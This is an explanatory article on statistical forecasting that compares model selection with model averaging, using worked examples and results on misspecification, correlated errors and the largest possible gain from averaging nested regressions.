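# Model averaging as a hedge against choosing the wrong forecasting model

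## What are model selection, model averaging and misspecification?

A forecaster may have several plausible statistical models, called candidate models, that disagree, and no way of knowing beforehand which will forecast best. The usual approach is model selection, in which the forecaster compares the candidates by some rule and forecasts with only one of them. In model averaging, the forecaster fits all the candidates to the same data and reports a weighted mean of their forecasts.

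In the lecture slides *Advanced Time Series and Forecasting*, Hansen (2012) forecasts US GDP growth with autoregressions, equations that predict next quarter's growth from growth in the last few quarters. An AR(2) uses the last two quarters, an AR(12) uses the last twelve, and an AR(0) uses only a constant. With data from 1960 to early 2012, the thirteen models from AR(0) to AR(12) forecast growth of 2.59 to 3.45 per cent for the next quarter, at an annual rate. The AR(2) ranks best under every selection rule Hansen applies, and it forecasts 2.65 per cent. The simple mean of the thirteen forecasts is 2.84 per cent.

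Whether to select or average models depends partly on the question. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, allows that selection might be right for someone who wants to identify the true model and knows that it is among the candidates. But a GDP forecast isn't about any particular model, and Steel sees no reason to tie it to one. Forecasters who select a model and then proceed as if it had generated the data will also usually be overconfident.

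Forecasters mostly date the subject from Bates and Granger (1969), who combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers in *The Combination of Forecasts* and found that the composite could have a lower mean squared error than either. They objected to keeping only the better forecast, because the discarded one nearly always contains some independent information. It may use variables that the other omits, or assume a different form of relationship between the same variables. They warned that, especially in the second case, the combination need not improve on the better forecast. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), they first corrected each set of forecasts for bias, then weighted the two equally at the start and gave more weight to whichever seemed to have the smaller errors. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 publications and noted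 that Laplace had considered combining estimates of regression coefficients in 1818. Clemen called the results "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining made forecasts more accurate, and found that simple methods often worked about as well as complex ones. This summary does not specify what the combined forecasts were compared with, and the choice of comparison matters a good deal.

### Measuring how good a forecast is

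Forecasters most often measure accuracy by squared error, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Its expected value is the forecast's risk. Forecasters can't observe this risk directly, so they use the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) instead, which is the average of the squared errors over a run of actual forecasts.

Risk under squared error has a part that no model can remove, the noise in the series itself, and two parts that depend on the model. Bias is the error that remains on average however much data one has, because the model leaves something out or has the wrong shape. Variance comes from estimating the model's coefficients on a limited sample: another sample would have given other coefficients and another forecast. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, write the trade-off out for a sequence of linear regressions in which each model adds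 one term to the last. Leaving noise aside, a model with m terms has risk

mσ²/n + (the sum of θⱼ² over the omitted terms),

where n is the number of observations, σ² the noise variance, and θⱼ² the explanatory power that term j would add. The first part is variance and the second is squared bias. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, every term costs 0.01. A term that would add only 0.005 is better left out, even though it really does belong in the equation. The true model and the best forecasting model can therefore be different models, and *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) makes the same point more generally: a simplified version of a complex true model may predict better until the sample is large.

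Forecasts that are whole probability distributions are usually judged by the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to what happened. Higher scores are better. A forecaster who put the chance of a price rise at 80 per cent scores log 0.8, or −0.22, if prices rise and log 0.2, or −1.61, if they fall. A forecaster who gave zero probability to what happened scores minus infinity.

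Whatever the measure, it has to be calculated on data that were not used to fit the model. Least squares chooses coefficients to make the errors within the sample small, so those errors make a model look more accurate than it is, especially a large model. In an out-of-sample evaluation, the forecaster fits the model on data up to some date, forecasts the next period, records the error, moves forward one period and repeats. Hansen warns that the results can be very sensitive to the number of periods evaluated.

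### Picking one model

A selection rule gives each candidate model a score, and the forecaster keeps the model with the lowest score. In the three best-known rules, k is the number of coefficients and s² is the mean squared error within the sample.

- AIC, the Akaike information criterion, is n log s² + 2k. More coefficients shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The result estimates how far the model's distribution lies from the true one, on a scale called the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
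- BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, is n log s² + k log n. With 200 observations log n is about 5.3, so each coefficient costs more than twice as much as under AIC and the rule tends to favour small models. If all candidates start out equally probable, the one with the lowest BIC is approximately the one most likely to be true.
- Cross-validation drops one observation, refits the model on the rest, predicts the missing value, and does this for every observation in turn. The mean of the squared prediction errors estimates the MSFE directly, and it does not require any candidate to be correct.

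These rules can disagree badly. For monthly changes in the ten-year US Treasury rate, Hansen finds that a version of AIC corrected for small samples selects the AR(22), while BIC and cross-validation both select the AR(2). Hansen attributes the gap between AIC and cross-validation to noise whose variance changes over time, which AIC does not account for. Even when two rules select the same model, its lead may be small. The cross-validation scores of the AR(2), AR(3) and AR(6) were 0.0768, 0.0769 and 0.0770, so a few more months of data might well have reversed the order. This is the sort of problem Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) mean in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* when they describe selection as potentially unstable and wasteful of information.

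### Averaging

If the N candidates give forecasts f₁, f₂ and so on, the averaged forecast is

f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_N f_N.

The weights usually lie between zero and one and add up to one, though some methods drop those conditions. Selection is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Equal weighting gives each of the N models a weight of 1/N. Optimal weights minimise expected loss, and in practice the forecaster has to estimate them from past errors. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by its posterior probability, the probability that it is the true model given the data. Stacking uses the weights that would have best predicted held-out observations.

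Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecast combinations* that writers sometimes use "model averaging" and "forecast combination" interchangeably. Combination allows a wider range of inputs, because the forecasts may come from experts or surveys as well as from models.

Averaging forecasts is equivalent to averaging coefficients in linear models, but not in general. Suppose one model predicts sales as 2 × price and another as 1 × price + 4 × temperature. Giving each half the weight produces 1.5 × price + 2 × temperature, the same as averaging the coefficients and counting the missing temperature term as zero. The 1.5 is hard to interpret because the first model's price coefficient includes some of the effect of temperature and the second's does not, but this is not a problem for forecasting. Forecasts from a straight-line trend and an exponential trend can also be averaged, even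 though the two equations have no common coefficients to average.

### When every candidate is wrong

Forecasters who average models use "misspecification" to mean that no candidate model exactly matches the process that generates the data. Statisticians distinguish three settings, using labels from a 1994 book by José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. Yao and colleagues define these settings roughly as follows.

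- M-closed: one of the candidates is the true model, and the forecaster does not know which.
- M-complete: a true model exists outside the list, and the forecaster has a belief about its form, but prefers the listed models because they are easier to compute or to explain.
- M-open: the true model is not on the list and nobody can write it down, for want of time, expertise or computing power.

The border between M-complete and M-open is not settled. In *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024), M-open means that one cannot even conceive of the generating process, and large-sample theorems have to assume M-complete because a proof must refer to some process. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) describes a variant, "M-completed", in which the analyst gives up on a true model and builds a rich reference model instead. The border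 between M-closed and the other cases matters most for judging whether averaging is a good hedge, and few applied forecasters can claim to be in the M-closed case. Steel thinks it unlikely that any single model captures reality adequately, certainly in the social sciences, and *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) treats both M-closed and M-complete as simplifications.

Omitted variables are a simple example of misspecification. In *Pooling of Forecasts*, Hendry and Clements (2002) imagine a quantity that depends on two sets of variables, and two investigators who each model it using a different set. Both models are wrong because each omits a set, so each forecast contains information that the other lacks. If the process is stable, the best remedy is to put all the variables into one equation, which would then be the true model. Averaging the two forecasts is generally second best.

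A model can also become wrong because the process changes. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, simulate a series that depends on its last four values for 50 periods, on its last two for the next 50, and on its last one for the final 50, with new coefficients each time. An AR(4) model has the right form at the start, but its coefficients are out of date after the first 50 periods, and refitting it on the whole history mixes data from the old and new processes.

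Some statisticians have cited misspecification as an objection to averaging forecasts. Clemen recounts that several discussants of a 1974 paper by Paul Newbold and Clive Granger argued that if adding a second forecast improves on a time-series model, that model was misspecified. This seems right, and it is a good reason to try to fix the model, but it is less of a reason to stop averaging if nobody knows how to fix it before the next forecast is due.

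### What an average has to beat

Whether averaging succeeds depends on what it is compared with. The easiest benchmark to beat is the worst candidate model. The model that a selection rule picks, which the forecaster would otherwise have used, is usually harder to beat. The hardest is the best single model in hindsight, the one with the lowest loss over the evaluation period. Forecasters cannot identify it when the forecasts are due. Hendry and Clements call it "insurance" when an average beats the worst forecast and dominance when it beats the best.

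They also rework data that Bates and Granger had used, an output index for the British gas, electricity and water industries, with one-year-ahead forecasts for 1950 to 1965. A straight-line trend has a sum of squared errors of 263.3, an exponential trend has 84.4, and an equally weighted average of the two forecasts has about 110. But the exponential trend was not the obvious choice at the time, because the straight line had the smaller accumulated error up to 1961 and fell behind only with a large miss in 1962. A forecaster who each year used whichever trend had the better record so far would have used the straight line from 1953 to 1962, then switched to the exponential trend, and finished with a sum of squared errors of about 96.

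Two stylised cases from Qian and colleagues illustrate the comparison. In the first, one candidate is the true model, which has a single explanatory variable, and the other contains only a constant. In the second, the outcome depends on two uncorrelated variables and each candidate omits one of them. The risks below assume coefficients and variances of 1 and a history long enough for a sensible rule to find the true model when there is one.

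| Case | Worst candidate | Candidate picked by a rule | Best in hindsight | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate is true (risk) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Each candidate omits a variable (risk) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| British utilities, 1950–65 (sum of squared errors) | 263.3 | about 96 | 84.4 | about 110 |

The average beats the worst candidate in every row, but it beats the best one only where both models are wrong in ways that offset each other. The middle benchmark, the risk of selection, depends on how good the selection rule is. Suppose that in the first case the history is short, and the rule wrongly picks the constant one time in three. Ignoring errors in the coefficients, its risk is then two-thirds of 1 plus one-third of 2, or 1.33. The average, at 1.25, now beats selection but still loses to the true model. It beats selection whenever the rule picks wrongly more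 than a quarter of the time. Qian and colleagues call the goal "combining for adaptation" when the most one can hope for is to match the best candidate, and "combining for improvement" when beating it is possible.

The choice of weights also matters. On the British data, Hendry and Clements reduce the sum of squared errors to 78.8, lower than either trend achieves alone, by giving the straight line a weight of 0.16 and the exponential 0.84. They point out that nobody could have used those weights, because calculating them requires knowing all sixteen errors. Theorists call an imaginary forecaster with this kind of knowledge an oracle. They distinguish the selection oracle, who knows the best model, from the averaging oracle, who knows the best weights. Many theorems show that a practical averaging method performs nearly as well as the averaging oracle. *Non-nested least-squares model averaging*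 (2026) points out that measuring what averaging gains over selection requires comparing the two oracles directly.

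## Why does averaging limit the damage from choosing a bad model?

When candidate models disagree, their errors partly cancel in the average. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) derives an identity for calculating exactly how much this reduces squared error. The paper is about neural networks, but the identity holds for any set of forecasts.

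Call the forecasts f₁ to f_N, their mean f̄ and the outcome y. The error of forecast i has two parts:

fᵢ − y = (f̄ − y) + (fᵢ − f̄).

Square both sides and average over the N forecasts. The cross term is 2(f̄ − y) times the average of the deviations fᵢ − f̄, and deviations from a mean always average to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

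The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread, measured as their average squared distance from the mean forecast. If two models forecast 10 and 16, the average forecast is 13 and the spread is 9, so the squared error of the average forecast is 9 less than the average squared error of the two models.

| Outcome | Squared error of 10 | Squared error of 16 | Mean of the two | Squared error of 13 |
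|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| 20 | 100 | 16 | 58 | 49 |

Suppose two models forecast 10 and 16, so their average is 13. If the outcome is 12, the average is closer than either model. If the outcome is 10, the average has a squared error of 9, while the better model has an error of 0. The average beats both models only when the outcome falls between 11.5 and 14.5, the middle half of the gap between the forecasts. Wang and colleagues note that forecasts rarely fall on opposite sides of the outcome in practice, because forecasters tend to use overlapping data and similar methods.

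A forecaster who tossed a coin to choose a model would expect a squared error of 10, 18 or 58 in the three cases. The average forecast's squared error is 9 lower each time. In general, it is never higher than the expected squared error of a model picked at random, and it is lower whenever the forecasts differ. This holds however the data arise, even when every candidate model is wrong. *Forecast with Forecasts* (2020) gives the version for unequal weights, which compares the weighted average with picking each model with a probability equal to its weight.

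The spread does not depend on the outcome, so the forecaster knows it in advance. The thirteen GDP forecasts in Hansen's slides range from 2.59 to 3.45 per cent with a mean of 2.84, which limits their spread to at most about 0.15. If growth turned out to be two points away from the average forecast, the average would have a squared error of 4, and a model picked at random would have an expected squared error of at most about 4.15. The choice among those thirteen models therefore mattered rather little for that quarter. The forecast was not necessarily safe, though, because models can agree closely and still all be wrong, as Krogh and Vedelsby point out.

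A similar guarantee holds for other measures of accuracy. The course notes *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* use Jensen's inequality to extend it to any concave scoring rule, including the log score, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes an exact generalisation of the identity that also covers the log score. Suppose one model gives a price rise a probability of 80 per cent, another gives it 20 per cent, and prices rise. Their log scores are −0.22 and −1.61, which average −0.92, while the averaged probability of 50 per cent scores a better −0.69. The protection is greatest when a model gives zero probability to what happens, which scores minus infinity. If that model is averaged equally with one that gave 60 per cent, the combined probability is 30 per cent, which scores −1.20.

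Under absolute error, the guarantee doesn't always mean that averaging beats choosing a model by coin toss. If the forecasts are 10 and 16 and the outcome is 10, the coin toss has an expected miss of 3, and the average forecast of 13 also misses by 3. Averaging does better under squared error in this case only because squaring makes one miss of 6 count for more than two misses of 3.

### What the identity does not guarantee

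An average can have a lower expected error than a model picked at random, even when it does worse than most of the candidates. Suppose nine models forecast 10, a tenth forecasts 30, and the outcome is 10. The average forecast is 12, with a squared error of 4, which is worse than nine of the ten models. But a model picked at random has an expected squared error of 40, because there is a one in ten chance of picking the model that misses by 20. Like insurance, averaging here leaves the forecaster slightly worse off in most cases but protects against a rare large loss.

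Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, compared the average with individual forecasts in almost 10,000 sets from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict output, prices and other indicators each quarter. The average beat every individual in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, and it beat most individuals in fewer than 70 per cent. McNees (1992), in *The uses and abuses of 'consensus' forecasts*, had found that roughly a third of individual forecasters were more accurate than the consensus for any given variable, and that the consensus's success against the rest was partly a tautology. Reia and Fontanari conclude that the average does not deserve its reputation, which seems right if that reputation is for beating everyone. But they count how often the average wins, not by how much, and the case for averaging as a hedge depends on the size of the rare large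 losses.

According to Reia and Fontanari, the identity does not imply that more disagreement makes for a better average, because the spread and the average error can't be varied independently. If the forecast of 16 in the first example were 22 and the outcome stayed at 12, the spread would rise from 9 to 36, but the average squared error would rise from 10 to 52, so the squared error of the average would rise from 1 to 16. In the survey data, the average was less accurate when the economists disagreed more. Krogh and Vedelsby recommend disagreement, but only if the individual errors do not grow.

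### How often a selection rule has to be right

Forecasters don't pick models at random, so the more useful comparison is with a selection rule that is usually right. In Qian and colleagues' case of a true model and a constant, averaging won if the rule picked the constant more than a quarter of the time. The true model there has an error variance of 1. The constant makes the same error and adds an unrelated one, also with a variance of 1, so its own variance is 2 and the covariance between the two models' errors is 1. Giving the worse model a weight of w adds w times that extra error, so the average has a variance of

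1 + w².

The optimal weight on the worse model is zero, and equal weights give 1.25. If a selector picks the worse model with probability p, independently of the coming error, the expected squared error is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 2 = 1 + p,

which is more than 1.25 once p is above a quarter. Averaging can therefore be the better policy even though the best possible weight on the second model is nothing. The reason is that the selector pays the full cost of the worse model with probability p, whereas the averager always gives it half the weight but pays only a quarter of the cost.

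The break-even point depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. The next table keeps the error variances at 1 and 2 and changes the covariance.

| Covariance of errors | Optimal weight on the worse model (from 0 to 1) | Variance of the equal average | Averaging beats selection if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | wins at any p |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
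| 1.41 | 0 | 1.46 | 0.46 |

The last row has the highest covariance that these variances allow. Winter and Nychka (2008) prove the general bound behind this case in *Model Averaging from a Geometrical Perspective*, showing that the root mean squared error of an average never exceeds the weighted mean of the models' root mean squared errors. So even in the worst case, a selector has to do noticeably better than a coin toss to beat the average.

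Suppose a forecaster picks whichever of two models has the smaller sum of squared past errors, and the errors are normal, independent over time and stable. If the error variances are 1 and 2 and the covariance is 1, the forecaster picks the worse model about 35 per cent of the time after one past forecast, 28 per cent after two, 23 per cent after three and 7 per cent after ten. Equal averaging is the better policy while this probability is above 25 per cent, which is only for the first two periods. If the worse model's variance is 1.1 instead of 2, the break-even point is still 25 per cent, but selection needs about 19 past forecasts to reach it. In this simple setting, averaging remains the better policy for longest when the models are nearly as good as each other, which is also when a wrong choice adds least to the forecast error.

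Real selectors may do better or worse than the formula implies. A rule might pick the generally worse model just when that model has a temporary advantage, which makes the mistake less harmful. But a change in the process can make a model's good record misleading.

The choice of model matters much more in a climate example. *Forecasting skill of model averages* (Winter and Nychka, 2009) compares 19 global climate models with observed winter temperatures in western, central and eastern North America for 1970 to 1999. The best model had a mean squared error of 0.08 and the worst 10.00, in squared degrees Celsius. The equally weighted average had an error of 0.39, which was worse than the best model's but better than those of the other eighteen. Choosing a model at random would have given an expected error of about 2.96, the mean of the nineteen individual errors. A selection rule that picked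 at random among the other eighteen whenever it missed the best model would need to find the best model about nine times in ten to match the average. A sensible rule would make smaller mistakes than that, so a lower success rate would probably be enough. The comparison covers only three regional averages, and the ranking could easily differ elsewhere.

When Winter and Nychka removed the best model, the average had an error of 0.45, while the best of the eighteen remaining models had 0.47. They also show that no average with non-negative weights can beat the best model if, for every pair of models, the mean product of their errors across observations is larger than the best model's mean squared error. This is because the average's mean squared error is a weighted mean of these pairwise figures and the models' own mean squared errors, none of which is below the best model's. An average can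 therefore beat the best model only if some of the candidates make sufficiently different errors.

### Two models that each omit something

Misspecified models often do make different errors. Hendry and Clements calculate how much averaging helps their two investigators, who each leave out what the other uses. With one variable each, the process is

y = β₁w + β₂z + e,

where e is noise that nobody can forecast. The first investigator uses only w and the second uses only z. Assume for now that w and z are uncorrelated and that the process is constant, and ignore errors in estimating the coefficients. Each investigator then gets the right coefficient on the variable they include, and the forecast errors are

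- β₂z + e for the model with w,
- β₁w + e for the model with z,
- ½β₁w + ½β₂z + e for the equal average.

The noise is the same in all three, so it drops out of the comparison. Choose units in which omitting w costs 1 and omitting z costs k, where k is less than 1. The model with w is then the better one. The average omits half of each variable's effect, and because halving an error quarters its square, the average loses

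(1 + k)/4.

This is always less than 1, so the average always beats the worse model. It beats the better model only if (1 + k)/4 is less than k, which requires k to be greater than 1/3.

| k | Loss of the worse model | Loss of the better model | Loss of the equal average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With k = 0.5, the average has a lower loss than either model. With k = 0.2, its loss is 0.1 higher than the better model's and 0.7 lower than the worse model's. A selector who picks the worse model with probability p has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.8p, so averaging is better when p is above 1/8. The average fails to beat the better model here only because the weights are equal. Giving the worse model a weight of one-sixth would reduce the loss to about 0.17, which is lower than either model's. In the first example of a selector, by contrast, no positive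 weight on the worse model could help.

A single model with both variables would still beat all of these forecasts, because its misspecification loss would be zero. Averaging is useful when nobody can build that model, perhaps because the investigators do not share their data or because neither knows what the other has found.

Correlation between the variables can make the average much better or much worse. Hendry and Clements ran a simulation with 100 observations, setting both coefficients to 1, the noise variance to 0.16 and the correlation between w and z to 0.75. The MSFE was 1.14 for the model with z, 0.60 for the model with w and 0.27 for their equally weighted average. With ten observations the figures were 1.28, 0.67 and 0.33, so the average still had the lowest error when the models had very little data.

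The average does so well because each included variable partly picks up the effect of the missing one. The estimated coefficients were 2.13 on z and 1.50 on w, well above their true values of 1. When w is unusually high relative to z, the model with w forecasts too high and the model with z forecasts too low, so the errors offset. But if the correlation is −0.75, with everything else unchanged, the same algebra gives the average an MSFE of about 0.76, compared with 1.14 for the worse model and 0.60 for the better one. The average beats the worse model in these examples, but whether it beats the better one depends on details that the forecaster may not know.

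### Errors that the candidates share

Adding more models to an average brings smaller and smaller gains, because no amount of averaging removes the errors that they have in common. Suppose N forecasts are unbiased, each has an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the sum contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of rσ² each. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

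σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N).

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the variance approaches rσ². With r = 0.5, averaging two forecasts reduces the variance to 75 per cent of that of one forecast, five to 60 per cent and twenty to 52.5 per cent, but no number of forecasts reduces it to 50 per cent. Whatever the correlation, five forecasts achieve four-fifths of the possible reduction and ten achieve nine-tenths. This is consistent with a 1978 study by Libby and Blashfield, cited by Clemen, which found that most of the improvement came from the first two or three forecasts.

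The formula does not require the models to be equally good. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) prove that, for any set of unbiased forecasts, it gives the mean squared error of an equal average of N of them, averaged over all possible groups of N. Here σ² is the mean of the individual variances, and r is the mean covariance divided by σ². The gains are again measured against a forecast picked at random, not against the best one.

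Estimates of r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1968 to 2023 range from 0.80 to 0.84 for output growth, depending on the forecast horizon, and from 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At the shortest horizon, averaging five forecasters reduced the mean squared error by about 16 per cent for growth and 34 per cent for inflation. Averaging fifteen reduced it by only another 3 and 6 percentage points. The economists in the survey use their own methods and judgement. Errors from models that one forecaster fits to one dataset are probably even more correlated, in which case the gains from averaging would be smaller.

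A high correlation between models' forecast errors does not by itself show whether the models share an avoidable mistake or only unpredictable noise. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) separates the part of a forecast error that nobody could have predicted, which all the forecasts share, from the remainder, which depends on the model. If unpredictable noise makes up 60 per cent of each model's error variance and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.6, and averaging many such models would remove nearly all the error that can be removed. But the correlation could also be 0.6 if there were less noise and the models shared a mistake. A better model could then have a smaller error than the average.

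In *Combining Forecasts*, Armstrong observes that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly, and recommends using different data or methods. Adding one reasonably accurate model of a different kind may therefore improve the average more than adding ten variants of a model already included.

Bias is the clearest example of a shared error. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) uses the error-minus-spread identity to show that when forecasters all have the same bias, the expected squared error of their average is the squared bias, plus the variance of one forecast, minus the expected spread. The spread can offset some of the variance, but the squared bias remains. If every candidate forecasts 2 too low on average, so does any weighted mean of them whose weights add up to one. The same is true of models that all omit the same important variable, unless another variable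 stands in for it. Reia and Fontanari's results suggest that shared bias is common among economists. When they replaced the real forecasters with simulated ones who had no bias, the average beat most individuals in practically every case, compared with fewer than 70 per cent of cases for the real forecasters.

Averaging cancels biases in opposite directions, but a forecaster who notices the biases can correct them directly instead. In the British utilities data, the straight-line trend forecast 2.1 too low on average and the exponential trend 1.1 too high. Hendry and Clements corrected each year's forecast by adding the model's mean error up to that point, which a forecaster could have done at the time. The corrected exponential trend alone had a sum of squared errors of 77.0, slightly below the 78.8 that the best fixed weights achieved with hindsight. Giving the corrected straight line any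 positive weight increased the error.

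## How much better can the best average be than the best single model?

The averaging oracle, which uses the best weights, can always put all the weight on one model, so its risk is never higher than that of the selection oracle, which uses the best single model. This is true for any list of candidates, but it doesn't show how large the gain is, and a gain of 1 per cent would hardly justify estimating weights.

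Peng and Yang (2022), in *On improvability of model selection by model averaging*, compared the best average with the best single model for nested regressions, in which each model adds terms to the previous one. This is a hard case for averaging because the models' biases cannot cancel. Every model omits whatever the largest one omits, and the smaller models omit more.

### The arithmetic of nested regressions

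Cui and Yang call σ²/n, the variance that each extra coefficient adds to the risk, the noise level. A term's strength, a, is the explanatory power it would add divided by the noise level. If the noise level is 0.01, a term that would add 0.04 has a strength of 4. The risks below are also given as multiples of the noise level.

Including a term adds 1 in variance, and omitting it adds *a* in squared bias. If the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, the selection oracle includes terms until *a* falls below 1, so each term adds min(*a*, 1) to its error.

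Averaging allows something in between. A term appears in every model above a certain size, so the averaged forecast uses its estimated coefficient multiplied by g, the total weight on the models that contain it. The term then costs

(1 − g)²a + g².

The first part is the squared bias from using only a fraction g of the coefficient, and the second is the variance of that fraction. Their sum is smallest at g = a/(1 + a), where it also equals a/(1 + a). For a = 1, the averaging oracle uses half the coefficient and the sum is ¼ + ¼ = ½, compared with 1 for either including or omitting the term. The best g falls as the terms get weaker, as non-negative weights require, so the oracle can give every term its best g at once.

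Every model contains the first term, which adds 1 to the risk under either oracle. Suppose five more terms have strengths of 100, 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.01.

| Strength of term | Selection oracle pays | Averaging oracle pays | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
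| Total | 4.26 | 3.50 | 0.76 |

The averaging oracle's risk is about 18 per cent lower than the single-model oracle's, and two-thirds of the reduction comes from the term with a strength of 1. Both oracles keep nearly all of a strong term and drop nearly all of a weak one. They differ on terms of intermediate strength, where keeping and dropping the term are about equally bad.

The 18 per cent reduction applies only to the part of the risk that depends on the model. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error in forecasting a new outcome, including the noise in that outcome, would fall by 0.7 per cent, from 1.0426 to 1.0350. Large gains in this literature can therefore look small in a table of forecast errors.

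The averaging oracle gives the six models, from smallest to largest, weights of 0.01, 0.19, 0.30, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01. A forecaster wouldn't need to find these exactly, because equal weights on the middle four models give a loss of 3.53, which is almost as good. Equal weights on all six give a loss of 6.12, which is worse than the best single model and slightly worse than the largest model, whose loss is 6. This is because the smallest model omits the term with a strength of 100. The equal average doesn't beat the best single model unless the forecaster first removes the smallest one. It is still a good hedge against a blind choice, since picking one of the six at random would have an expected loss of 22.2.

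### Why the gain stops at one half

Each term after the first adds a/(1 + a) to the averaging oracle's error. It adds a to the selection oracle's error when a is less than 1, and 1 when a is more than 1. In the first case, a/(1 + a) is more than half of a because 1 + a is less than 2. In the second, it is more than ½. Averaging therefore removes at most half the error from a term, and exactly half only when a = 1. It removes none from the first term. Cui and Yang show that with p terms the gain is therefore at most (p − 1)/(2p), which is 42 per cent for six terms and approaches 50 per cent as the number of terms grows.

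Xu and Zhang (2022), in *From Model Selection to Model Averaging*, prove the one-half limit for large samples in a wider class of nested regressions. The regression terms may be correlated and may enter in groups, and some may have coefficients of zero. The noise may be autocorrelated or have a variance that changes between observations. Xu and Zhang still assume that the groups enter in order of importance.

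Averaging nested models therefore can't improve the rate at which risk falls as data accumulate. It can only lower the risk by some fraction at each sample size. They also find that the precise weights matter little. Allowing only multiples of 1/N as weights raises the averaging oracle's risk by at most 1/(2N) of the selection oracle's risk, and dropping the rule that weights add to one brings no substantial benefit in large samples.

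### Slowly and rapidly shrinking coefficients

Peng and Yang found that, as the sample grows, the averaging oracle keeps a substantial advantage if the coefficients shrink slowly from one term to the next, but loses it if they shrink fast. Coefficients of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are a slow case, because the coefficient at position 2j is always half the one at position j. If the coefficients fall exponentially, that ratio goes to zero as j grows, which makes them a fast case.

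Xu and Zhang give an exact formula for the slow case. With coefficients of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and enough candidate models, the ratio of the averaging oracle's risk to the selection oracle's approaches π/4, a reduction in risk of about 21 per cent. Risk here falls only with the square root of the sample size, so a forecaster using the best single model would need about 62 per cent more data to match the best average.

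In the fast case the gain disappears, but very slowly. If the coefficients are e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³, … and the noise variance is 1, the formulas above give a gain of 18 per cent with 100 observations, 13 per cent with 1,000 and 8 per cent with a million. The gain is negligible in the limit, as the theorem states, but a macroeconomist with a few hundred quarters of data is far from that limit.

The list of candidates must also be long enough. Xu and Zhang prove that the gain is negligible if the largest candidate is much smaller than the model that would forecast best. All the candidates then omit the same important terms, and averaging cannot restore them. In the slow case, their formula gives a gain of 1.5 per cent if the largest candidate is half the best size, 11 per cent if it is the best size and 20 per cent if it is twice that size.

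These comparisons matter in practice because, under suitable conditions, AIC does about as well as the best single model in large samples, and Mallows averaging does about as well as the best average. Mallows averaging chooses weights by their fit within the sample plus a penalty for the number of coefficients. Xu and Zhang simulated both methods with samples of 50 to 4,000 observations. When the coefficients shrank slowly, the gap between the methods did not close as the sample grew, but when they shrank fast, it became very small. Peng and Yang conclude that AIC's efficiency, which statisticians often cite in its favour, shows only that it does about as well as the best single model, not that it forecasts as well as possible.

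The same pattern appears in time series. *Model Averaging Prediction for Possibly Nonstationary Autoregressions* (Lin, 2023) considers series that depend on infinitely many past values, so every candidate AR(k) model is misspecified. If the approximation error shrinks slowly as lags are added, the potential gain from averaging remains a nonzero fraction of the best model's risk, excluding unpredictable noise, as the sample grows. If the error shrinks exponentially, that fraction tends to zero.

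Lin attributes the gain to the way small and large models combine. The squared error of an average contains a term for every pair of models. For two models of different sizes, this term is the smaller model's variance plus the larger model's squared bias, which are the lower values of each. In the example with six terms, the models with three and four terms tie with a squared error of 4.26. Their pairwise term is 3 in variance plus 0.26 in squared bias, or 3.26. The squared error of their equal average is half of 4.26 plus half of 3.26, or 3.76. Cui and Yang prove a general version, in which an equal average of two tied best models that differ by d terms has a squared error d/2 lower than either model. Averaging therefore helps most when very different models look equally good, which is also when selecting one is close to choosing at random.

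### Signals near the noise level

Term strengths may follow patterns other than slow or fast shrinkage, such as a few strong terms, a group of doubtful ones and a long tail of weak ones. Cui and Yang settle the general case for ordered terms with independent noise of constant variance. They calculate the share of the selection oracle's risk that comes from terms with strengths between 1/c and c, where c is a number above 1. The gain from averaging remains substantial as the sample grows if and only if this share stays above some positive level for some fixed c. The gain vanishes if and only if the share goes to zero for every fixed c.

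This explains the earlier results. With coefficients of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, about 29 per cent of the selection oracle's risk comes from terms within a factor of two of the noise level, however large the sample. With exponential coefficients, each strength is about 7.4 times the next, so at most one term can be that close to the noise level. That term adds at most 1 to the risk, while the number of strong terms grows with the sample.

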